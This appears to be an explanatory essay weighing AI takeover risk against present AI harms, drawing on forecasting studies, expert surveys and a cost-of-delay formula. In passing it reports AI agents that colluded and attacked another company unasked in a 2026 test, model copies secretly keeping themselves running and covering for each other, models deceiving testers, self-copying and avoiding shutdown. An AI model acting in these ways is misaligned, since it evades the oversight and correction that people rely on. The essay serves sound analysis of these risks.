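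The claim is mostly right about AI in late 2026, since nobody has shown a system that invented a final goal of its own. It is less useful as a forecast, because developers change how they train models every few months and increasingly train them to work for longer and more independently.

### Slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three steps that headlines about AI tend to merge. Researchers invent methods, such as language models, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then change how they work to use the products. Methods can improve suddenly, but changing how people work has usually taken decades. After Edison opened his first central generating station, nearly 40 years passed before electricity showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained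 their workers differently.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on someone having already spotted the problem. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators move carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

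Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI threatens human control only if becoming more capable also makes it more powerful, and people then can't stop it from misusing that power. Many safety researchers assume that capable systems will become powerful, so they try to make them trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power, through auditing, monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs. They think companies will mostly want this anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They also expect more and more human jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

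The plan works only if people who have AI to help them can keep up with AI acting alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can, outside a few areas like chess where speed is decisive. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats both predictions as already false or about to be. The forecasting prediction is certainly in doubt. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. An analysis in July had put the best systems level with superforecasters. The prediction has not strictly failed, because matching superforecasters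 is not meaningfully outperforming them, and the prediction was mainly about teams of trained people.

The reply also discusses chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer playing together would beat the best computer. That was true for a while, but by about 2013 the human added nothing to the computer's play.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of the argument about slow adoption, but objects that slow adoption reflects the institutions involved and is weak evidence about the technology they are adopting. Even if AI spreads slowly, it can bring changes that electricity never did, because electricity could not replace human thought. The essay also argues that smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread within years, are better comparisons for the speed of adoption than electricity and the personal computer.

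The evidence since 2025 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. The last row of Todd's table is the kind of prediction they make, and it came true while AI progressed much faster than almost anyone expected. This is somewhat reassuring if the main worry is Critch's story, in which companies automate their management one by one until people can't stop the process.

It is much less reassuring about Cotra's route through an AI company. That route needs only one organisation to hand over its work quickly, and an AI company would be one of the fastest adopters in the world. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written about 90% of its own code. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, rather than while companies are developing it, but the July attack came from a company's internal test, and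 most of the agents ran on a model the company had not released. They also leave out military AI because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. That is reasonable for an essay, but armed forces are one of the places where a transfer of power to machines would matter most.

### Whether failures will come early enough to correct

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system that takes orders too literally would never get near real power, because a system has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. In their example, a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores the traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might behave well in tests and badly later. They call such deception an important engineering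 problem and point out that testers have advantages. Testers can look inside the system, use other AI to examine it and put several independent defences in its way.

For these reasons Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show it. They think it resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI catastrophe is closer to nuclear war, the chance of which depends on choices that nobody has made yet. That seems right for the scenarios in which takeover depends on how companies and governments behave, since we can't learn from research on a model whether its owner will act on a warning.

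Testing systems one at a time also misses failures that arise only when they interact. An owner can catch a robot stealing paperclips by testing it alone. The July agents were also being tested, but the important behavior came after they found each other, so a test of a single agent would not have shown it. The failure was still small compared with a takeover, and people did find out about it, so it also fits the prediction that failures come early. Finding the failure does not guarantee that anyone will correct its cause.

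In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some forecasters said that smaller AI disasters would serve as warnings and lead governments to impose protections before a far larger one could happen. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then at about 2%. Both groups gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

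The best evidence against relying on this comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, which they wrote in autumn 2026 for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, calls the recent extinction warnings sincere but wrong. Yet they agree with the people giving those warnings that societies prepare badly for disasters. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory germ that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation.

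They take this as a reason to make society more resilient to all kinds of shocks. It also weakens their argument that people will correct AI's failures in time, because COVID-19 was about as clear a warning as possible. They could answer that a company has stronger reasons to fix its own product than a government has to prepare for a rare disease. That is true when the failure costs the company money, as regulators have ensured in industries like aviation.

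### What 22 forecasters couldn't settle

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether careful discussion could bring the two camps closer to agreement. It recruited 11 sceptics, who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 concerned experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Most of the experts were recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and by video call, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned expert spent 31.

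The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain why the groups still disagreed.

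The participants searched for what the institute called cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that such demonstrations would move them more than theoretical arguments had. If no such abilities appeared, the concerned group would worry less. But for a typical pair from the two groups, the institute expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. Economic growth and progress on most capability tests, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes, and whether the participants' peers would change their minds was a better one.

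The real divisions were about four other matters:

- how long it will take before AI is far more capable than humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Three of these are close to reasons for calling the danger distant, so the participants were having much the same argument. The exception, the difficulty of killing everyone, matters because of how the institute defined an existential catastrophe. Its definition covered extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left either fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. AI systems that took permanent control but kept people fed and housed would not qualify. The sceptics' 0.12% therefore leaves out takeovers of that kind, and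 their estimate for takeover in general could be a good deal higher.

The groups were much closer about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. Both thought AI would very probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. So the sceptics expect centuries in which very capable AI exists and people are still in charge. The groups differed because the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group was thinking of the large animals that died out on most continents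 after humans arrived.

The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so 0.12% and 20% mark two ends of a debate and don't describe experts in general.

### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered questions about AI catastrophe in May and June 2026, shortly before the July incident. In September the institute put similar questions to four leading AI models, and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the results. The table gives median estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

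| Who made the estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid scenario it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models may be as good as superforecasters at questions whose answers people can already check, but nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050.

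AI researchers gave higher figures when AI Impacts asked a broader question, about extinction or any similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is closer to takeover than the institute's questions are. The median answer in December 2024 was 10%, twice the figure of a year before, and the mean was 18%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, so a layperson can't simply defer to the experts. The definition of catastrophe matters as much as the choice of expert. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 specialists gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

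Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an older essay that they republished in autumn 2026, argues that extinction by AI has neither similar past cases nor a reliable theory, so the estimates are intuitions that look like measurements. By contrast, an insurer can estimate your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel, so he does not oppose forecasting in general. He and Kapoor are right that little supports any particular figure, but their objection applies to 0.12% as much as to 20%, so nobody can cite the low estimates as evidence that the danger is remote.

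### Why bad forecasts of capability don't refute a low estimate

Superforecasters gave some of the lowest odds of catastrophe, and they also underestimated AI progress the most. It is tempting to conclude that their odds of catastrophe must be too low as well. They may be, but the second error doesn't follow from the first. Leaving aside disasters that weaker AI might cause, the estimate has two parts:

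chance of catastrophe by 2100 = chance that very capable AI exists by then × chance of catastrophe if it does

In the 2023 study, the sceptics put the first part, the arrival of very capable AI, at 90%, so their overall estimate of 0.12% implies about 0.13% for the second. The concerned group's estimates of 88% for the first part and 20% overall imply about 23% for the second. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. If the progress Todd describes had convinced the sceptics that very capable AI was certain, their overall estimate would have risen only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. The two groups already agreed about the part that Todd's evidence bears on, and almost all their disagreement was about what happens afterwards.

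Speed could still affect the second part, since AI that arrives early leaves people less time to prepare. The experts in the 2026 panel thought so, and their estimate for 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. Multiplying the sceptics' figure by five gives 0.6%, still about a thirtieth of the concerned group's.

The poor record does more damage to the sceptics' authority, because part of the reason for taking a figure like 0.12% seriously was that superforecasters are usually right, and they have not been right about AI. That doesn't make 20% correct, since the worried experts have no record of predicting takeovers either. But the average of a very low estimate and a high one stays very low only if the low estimate gets nearly all the weight. Someone who trusts the sceptics nine times as much as the concerned group would arrive at 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%,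 nearly all of it from the concerned group's estimate.

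## What makes a risk urgent, and why present harms are put first

When to act on a risk depends on its urgency, which is how much people lose by acting later instead of now. The probability of catastrophe alone doesn't determine this, so someone who accepts the sceptics' figure of 0.12% could want work on AI takeover to start sooner than someone who accepts the worried group's 20%.

A smaller danger can be more urgent than a larger one if there is less time to prevent it. Suppose a driver parks in town in July. Her parking meter runs out in five minutes, and her car has summer tyres, which grip badly on snow and ice. The tyres could kill her on an icy road, while an expired meter would only get her a fine. But she loses nothing by waiting to change the tyres, because a garage can do it in an hour on any day before winter. The meter is more urgent because she has only five minutes to avoid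 the fine.

A distant danger can be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. A 30-year-old who fears being poor in old age has 35 years until retirement, but would lose a lot by waiting to save. If savings grow by 5% a year after inflation, £1 saved at 30 is worth about £5.50 at 65, but £1 saved at 50 is worth only about £2.10.

A risk's probability doesn't determine how urgent it is either. A person who steps on a dirty nail is very unlikely to get tetanus, but a booster is urgent because it helps only if it comes before the illness takes hold. And a harm that is certain isn't urgent if nothing anyone does this year would change it.

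People who put present harms first have to show that delaying work on those harms does serious damage, and that delaying work on AI takeover does less. Their arguments mostly support the first claim much better than the second.

### Victims who can't wait

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter in which it called on AI companies to pause their largest experiments and asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied within days with three co-authors. They wrote that the harms of AI are already here and come from what people and companies do with it. Their examples included exploited workers, data taken on a massive scale, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

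Their argument assumes that a harm with actual victims should come before one that may never happen. The argument is stronger because many of these victims can't get back what they lose. An expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gave a medical example. Doctors use statistical formulas to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and some of these formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups. Those patients look healthier than they are, so they are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. If a formula like this causes a hundred deaths a year, then a hundred more people die if it is fixed a year late.

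The same expert asked what the harm should be compared with. Without the formula, doctors might need an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance wouldn't cover. The deaths would still be real, but the number the formula causes depends on what would have happened without it, so present harms can be hard to measure too.

The usual reply is that a small chance of a very large loss can be worse than a certain but smaller one. A 1% chance of losing a million lives is an average loss of 10,000, which is more than a certain loss of 100. Critics can answer that the 1% is made up, whereas the people being harmed now are real. That is a fair reason not to let the calculation decide everything, but an unreliable estimate may be too low as well as too high. The certainty of present harms is an excellent reason to start on them immediately, but it doesn't show that work on preventing AI takeover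 can wait.

### Remedies that people can test

In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. They thought other AI risks were as important as extinction and much more urgent, partly because people can reduce present harms without waiting for a scientific advance that nobody can predict.

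Gebru's own research supports this. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst of them got 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong, while none got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the programs again, in work published the next year, all three companies had released new versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. The researchers had found a harm and measured it, the companies had changed their products, and a second test showed how much better they had become. (A more accurate program can still do harm, for example if police use it to track people.)

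People can now test some of the steps towards an AI takeover, such as whether copies of a model would report a plot and whether agents that should be isolated can reach each other. Nobody can run a before-and-after test on a takeover itself. There were hardly any capable agents to test in May 2023, so Lazar and colleagues had a much better case for putting present harms first than they would have today.

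They also believed that most of the people who signed the statement thought runaway AI was a way off, and concluded that more urgent risks deserved more weight. As the pension example shows, that conclusion also requires that either preparation will be quick or nobody can usefully begin yet. They appealed to an unpredictable advance to supply this premise. If we don't know what the dangerous systems will look like, we may waste effort preparing for the wrong ones. This was a reasonable worry about a lot of early work on superintelligence, but it's much less convincing about monitoring large groups of agents, because companies already run such groups.

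Lazar and colleagues also argued that if the industry leaders who had signed really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This was a good but imperfect test of sincerity, since a company head may believe both that the danger is near and that a rival would carry on anyway. Some of the people now giving warnings, including Christiano, do think the danger is near.

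### Limited money and attention

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, acknowledges that AI takeover could become a serious problem, but recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, especially as their resources shrink. It also welcomes governments' move away from existential risk at their AI summit in Paris in February 2025, after two years of conferences focused on safety.

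Much of the case for putting present harms first depended on the view that AI was far from having the necessary capabilities. In July 2025, Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to solve the problem. Just over a year later, METR was reporting on how much AI had sped up AI research. Putting present harms first could still be right, but it now needs a different justification.

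The commentary said research on misalignment can and should continue, partly because work on today's systems might give clues about later ones. Its disagreement with people who want more work on takeover is therefore about how to divide a budget, and is much smaller than the headlines on either side suggest.

Work on present harms and work on AI takeover don't always compete for the same people or money. An investigator who looks into unfair loan decisions couldn't easily switch to testing swarms of agents, and some donors who pay for research on AI takeover would not otherwise pay for research on loans. Legislators do have to choose, because a committee that spends the spring on one AI bill has less time for another, and a minister has limited time for AI.

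Even when two problems share a budget, the more urgent one shouldn't necessarily get most of it. The driver should feed the meter first, but once she has paid for the afternoon, more coins won't help, and she should ring the garage. The right split depends on how much good the next hour or pound would do for each problem, which depends on how much people have already spent on it. Few arguments for putting present harms first include this comparison, and many arguments for working on takeover also omit it.

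### Whose interests the warnings serve

An essay in the science magazine Undark says that the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about extinction, and suggests that pointing to a hypothetical threat is far easier for them than dealing with the harm their products do now. Lazar and colleagues add that the rules these companies proposed for future rogue AI would strengthen the companies' own position. For instance, a giant company might easily afford a licence to train large models that a small competitor could not.

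This is a good reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but it is little evidence about whether the danger is real. People can profit from the fear of a real danger, as sellers of fire extinguishers do. AI companies also have strong reasons to play the danger down. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker regulation, which is hard to do while telling them that the product may escape human control. Some people who give warnings also have no product to sell, such as Christiano, who was a government official.

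Another part of the argument is the empirical claim that fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose the analysis after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

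Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People in every group were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. The study found no sign that fear of an AI takeover has distracted the public from bias and fraud.

In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. That qualifier is needed because the experiments leave open several ways in which it could happen. Participants could tick "very worried" for both kinds of risk, but a legislator who gives one bill a hearing may have to drop another, and a funder with a fixed sum faces the same problem. The participants also read only a few headlines on one occasion, so the experiments did not test how years of coverage might change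 what editors and ministers think the subject is.

To find out whether talk of AI takeover has distracted legislators, researchers would have to look at what legislators did. For example, they could count hearings, bills and grants on discrimination or fraud before and after the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023, and compare countries where the warnings got a lot of attention with countries where they got little. The results would be harder to interpret than those of an experiment, because ChatGPT was changing the politics of AI at the same time, but they would be directly about the legislators the critics are worried about. For now, there is good evidence against the claim that the warnings distract the public, and little evidence either way about governments.

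### People misusing AI before AI acts alone

Lazar and colleagues also argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and to do it much earlier. If an AI system can break into a bank, so can anyone who controls it, and some people already want to rob banks. To rob a bank unasked, the system would need the same ability and also a goal of its own that leads it to do so.

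Misuse did come first, as they expected. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. Only eight months later, in July 2026, the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and other attacks may have stayed secret, but the short gap makes it hard to rely on a long period in which misuse is the only worry.

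The order would matter more if protection against misuse also protected people from AI acting alone. Some of it does, such as fixing security holes that both criminals and AI would exploit. But checking customers' identities and training models to refuse criminal requests can't stop an attack that no one requested.

The argument also fits some routes to takeover better than others. A terrorist might well use AI to make a weapon before any AI system decided to make one. But it's hard to think of a human version that would come before Cotra's scenario, in which copies of a model secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company and recruit their successors. A person could plant something similar, but the danger in her scenario comes from the copies' willingness to cover for one another.

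### What 272 experts ranked

Saeri and colleagues compared near-term and long-term risks on a single scale in the survey behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's figures for 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

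Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, and misalignment, which ranked lower.

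| Risk | Average severity if nothing changes (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
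| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | At least 5% |
| Misalignment | Below the top five | About 17% | 9% |

The top five risks are nearly tied, with only 0.05 points between first and fifth place. Misalignment ranks below false information despite having a higher chance of catastrophe, because the average also counts moderate harm. A risk that is almost sure to do substantial damage can outrank one that will probably do less but might do far more. An official who wants to reduce the damage of a typical year would use the severity column, while one who wants to avoid the worst outcomes would use the others and move misalignment up.

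The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" explicitly includes mass harm caused by misaligned systems, so the top row of the table includes some of the worry about AI acting against people. We can't tell how much, because the experts gave one rating for all the ways such capabilities might cause harm.

The 17% estimate for misalignment includes catastrophes other than takeover. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, an outcome that did several kinds of harm was classified by the worst of them, so financial loss alone could qualify. One expert gave the example of a programming agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a task. This would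 cost a small company a few thousand dollars, but the same mistake in a national database of airline passengers would cause mayhem. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

The survey's figures may also be too high. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part, and others nominated themselves. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to accept an invitation or nominate themselves, and they may worry most about their own specialism. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and note that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than superforecasters do. The experts disagreed especially sharply about the chance of catastrophe from misalignment, for which there are no past cases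 to judge by.

In other respects the survey was tilted towards near-term risks. Its period ended in September 2030, so it excluded a catastrophe in 2031, however likely an expert thought it was. If you asked 30-year-olds which money problems would hurt them most in the next five years, pensions would come near the bottom of the list, but they would still need to save for retirement. Even so, the experts gave misalignment a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, about the same as competition between developers.

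Burnham's summary for MIT's business school, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, presents the results as a ranking of urgency. But the experts rated how bad and how likely each risk was. The researchers did not ask how hard each risk would be to reduce, what reducing it would cost, or how much anyone would lose by waiting.

The estimates with pragmatic efforts come closest to an answer. The experts thought such efforts would nearly halve the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, from about 17% to 9%. They expected similar falls for dangerous capabilities, weapons and competition. Environmental harm and inequality, to which AI already contributes, would stay at 12% and 11%. If these experts are right, it isn't true that present harms have workable remedies and misalignment doesn't. But the comparison is rough, since a risk that starts high has further to fall,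 and the experts may have had different efforts in mind.

The survey also had a category for multi-agent risks, which included collusion between AI systems, conflict between them, failures that spread from one system to another, and new security holes. Even a precise rating of this category would therefore not measure the risk of collusion alone. The category was not among the top five by severity. Respondents gave it, like every other risk in the survey, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts to reduce it.

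The 109 experts who said they knew about multi-agent risks had different views of them. One called them more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own, and thought ordinary controls on each system would deal with much of the problem. Another worried less about a single system suddenly becoming superhuman than about many capable agents working together faster than people can follow. A third expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

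All of them answered at least eight months before the July 2026 incident. One expert had worried that if 100 or 200 agents linked up across several continents, no one would know what was going on. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents linked up inside a single company's test.

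## Why a distant risk may still need work now

Preparing for an AI takeover could be urgent even if the danger is 15 years away, because the preparation might take 15 years. Three other arguments for starting early are that people may never get a warning they all accept, that nobody could undo a takeover, and that rules about how agents communicate and identify themselves get harder to change once many people rely on them. The four arguments are independent of each other and favour different kinds of work.

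### Research that money can't speed up

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, thought Andrew Ng was wrong to compare the danger to overpopulation on Mars. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he imagined that astronomers had found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He wrote that nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

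Russell is right that when to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as when the danger will arrive. In other ways, his comparison with an asteroid is a poor one. Astronomers could calculate an asteroid's path, so engineers would know what they had to deflect and by when. Nobody knows when an AI takeover would happen, or whether one ever will, and work done today may address the wrong kind of system. However, companies and governments could postpone more capable AI, which they couldn't do with an asteroid.

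Some research takes years however much money people spend on it, because each step needs the results of the one before. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they can start the next.

Good ideas can also take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union once wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, but each needed to see that the other had done so. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could watch. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord remarks that people come up with ideas like this only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time.

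Ord was unsure how early such work has to start, since the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. AI may shorten that lead time, since it already speeds up AI research and could do the same for safety research. It would help less with a treaty, a new law or the training of inspectors, which take time because people have to agree or learn. The argument from lead time is therefore stronger for institutions than for technical problems whose answers a computer can check.

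### What a delay costs

This formula gives the average loss from putting off a piece of work:

value of starting now = [F(L + d) − F(L)] × q × r × H

- F(t) is the chance that the danger has arrived within t years. Here, that means that AI systems capable of a takeover exist.
- L is the number of years the work takes, and d is the delay in years.
- q is the chance that the work succeeds.
- r is the chance of catastrophe without the work, once the danger has arrived.
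- H is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

Suppose the work takes eight years and people put it off for five, so they finish in year 13 instead of year 8. The delay matters only if the danger arrives between those years. If it arrives earlier, the work would have been unfinished even without the delay, and if it arrives later, the work will be finished despite the delay.

With invented values of F(8) = 15% and F(13) = 30%, the chance of that is 15%. If the work has a 20% chance of succeeding and the chance of catastrophe without it is 10%, the delay adds expected harm of 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 0.3% of H. If H were the deaths of 8 billion people, that would be 24 million deaths on average, although the delay would make no difference 997 times in 1,000.

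The table changes some inputs and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Value of starting now |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% of H |
| r = 23% | 0.69% of H |
| r = 0.13% | 0.004% of H |
| q = 2% | 0.03% of H |
| F(13) = 16%, so the danger probably comes much later | 0.02% of H |
| F(8) = 60% and F(13) = 70%, so it probably comes sooner | 0.2% of H |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the concerned experts implied a value of roughly 23% for r, and the sceptics implied roughly 0.13%. The first figure is nearly 180 times the second, so r accounts for most of the disagreement between the two groups. The success rate q matters just as much in the formula, and nobody has measured it.

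The timing of the danger matters only because it affects the chance that the danger arrives in the gap. Someone who expects it very soon should therefore favor quicker projects over eight-year ones. If F(2) = 20% and F(7) = 55%, the expected loss from putting off a two-year project for five years is 0.7% of H. Someone who is sure that the danger is more than 13 years away loses nothing by putting off the eight-year project for five years, and is right to call the danger distant for this purpose.

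### Smoke but no alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued against waiting for a clear sign before working hard on the risk, because no such sign would come. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

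Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so each saw only calm faces. A fire alarm gets people out of the building although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected many signs of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), all of them open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion, for example, people mostly learned that a program could win at chess with narrow methods, and learned little about progress towards AGI. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction,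 three years before he supervised the first one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

Yudkowsky has been right that people would disagree about the signs. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* recounts that people once proposed playing Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars as signs that AGI was imminent. AI has since done all of these, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. Experts who studied the July 2026 incident also disagreed about whether it was a step towards takeover or a lapse in basic security. But Yudkowsky attributed much of the silence about the risk to fear of embarrassment, and that fear has faded. Company heads and former officials now warn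 publicly about AI takeover, but there is no agreement on what to do about it.

Some people still expect warnings early enough to act on. According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of a 2019 interview, Hanson, an economist, thought that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds that miners used to detect gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about his proposal, points out that canaries help only if there is ample time between their collapse and the arrival of AGI. In the formula, that time must be at least L.

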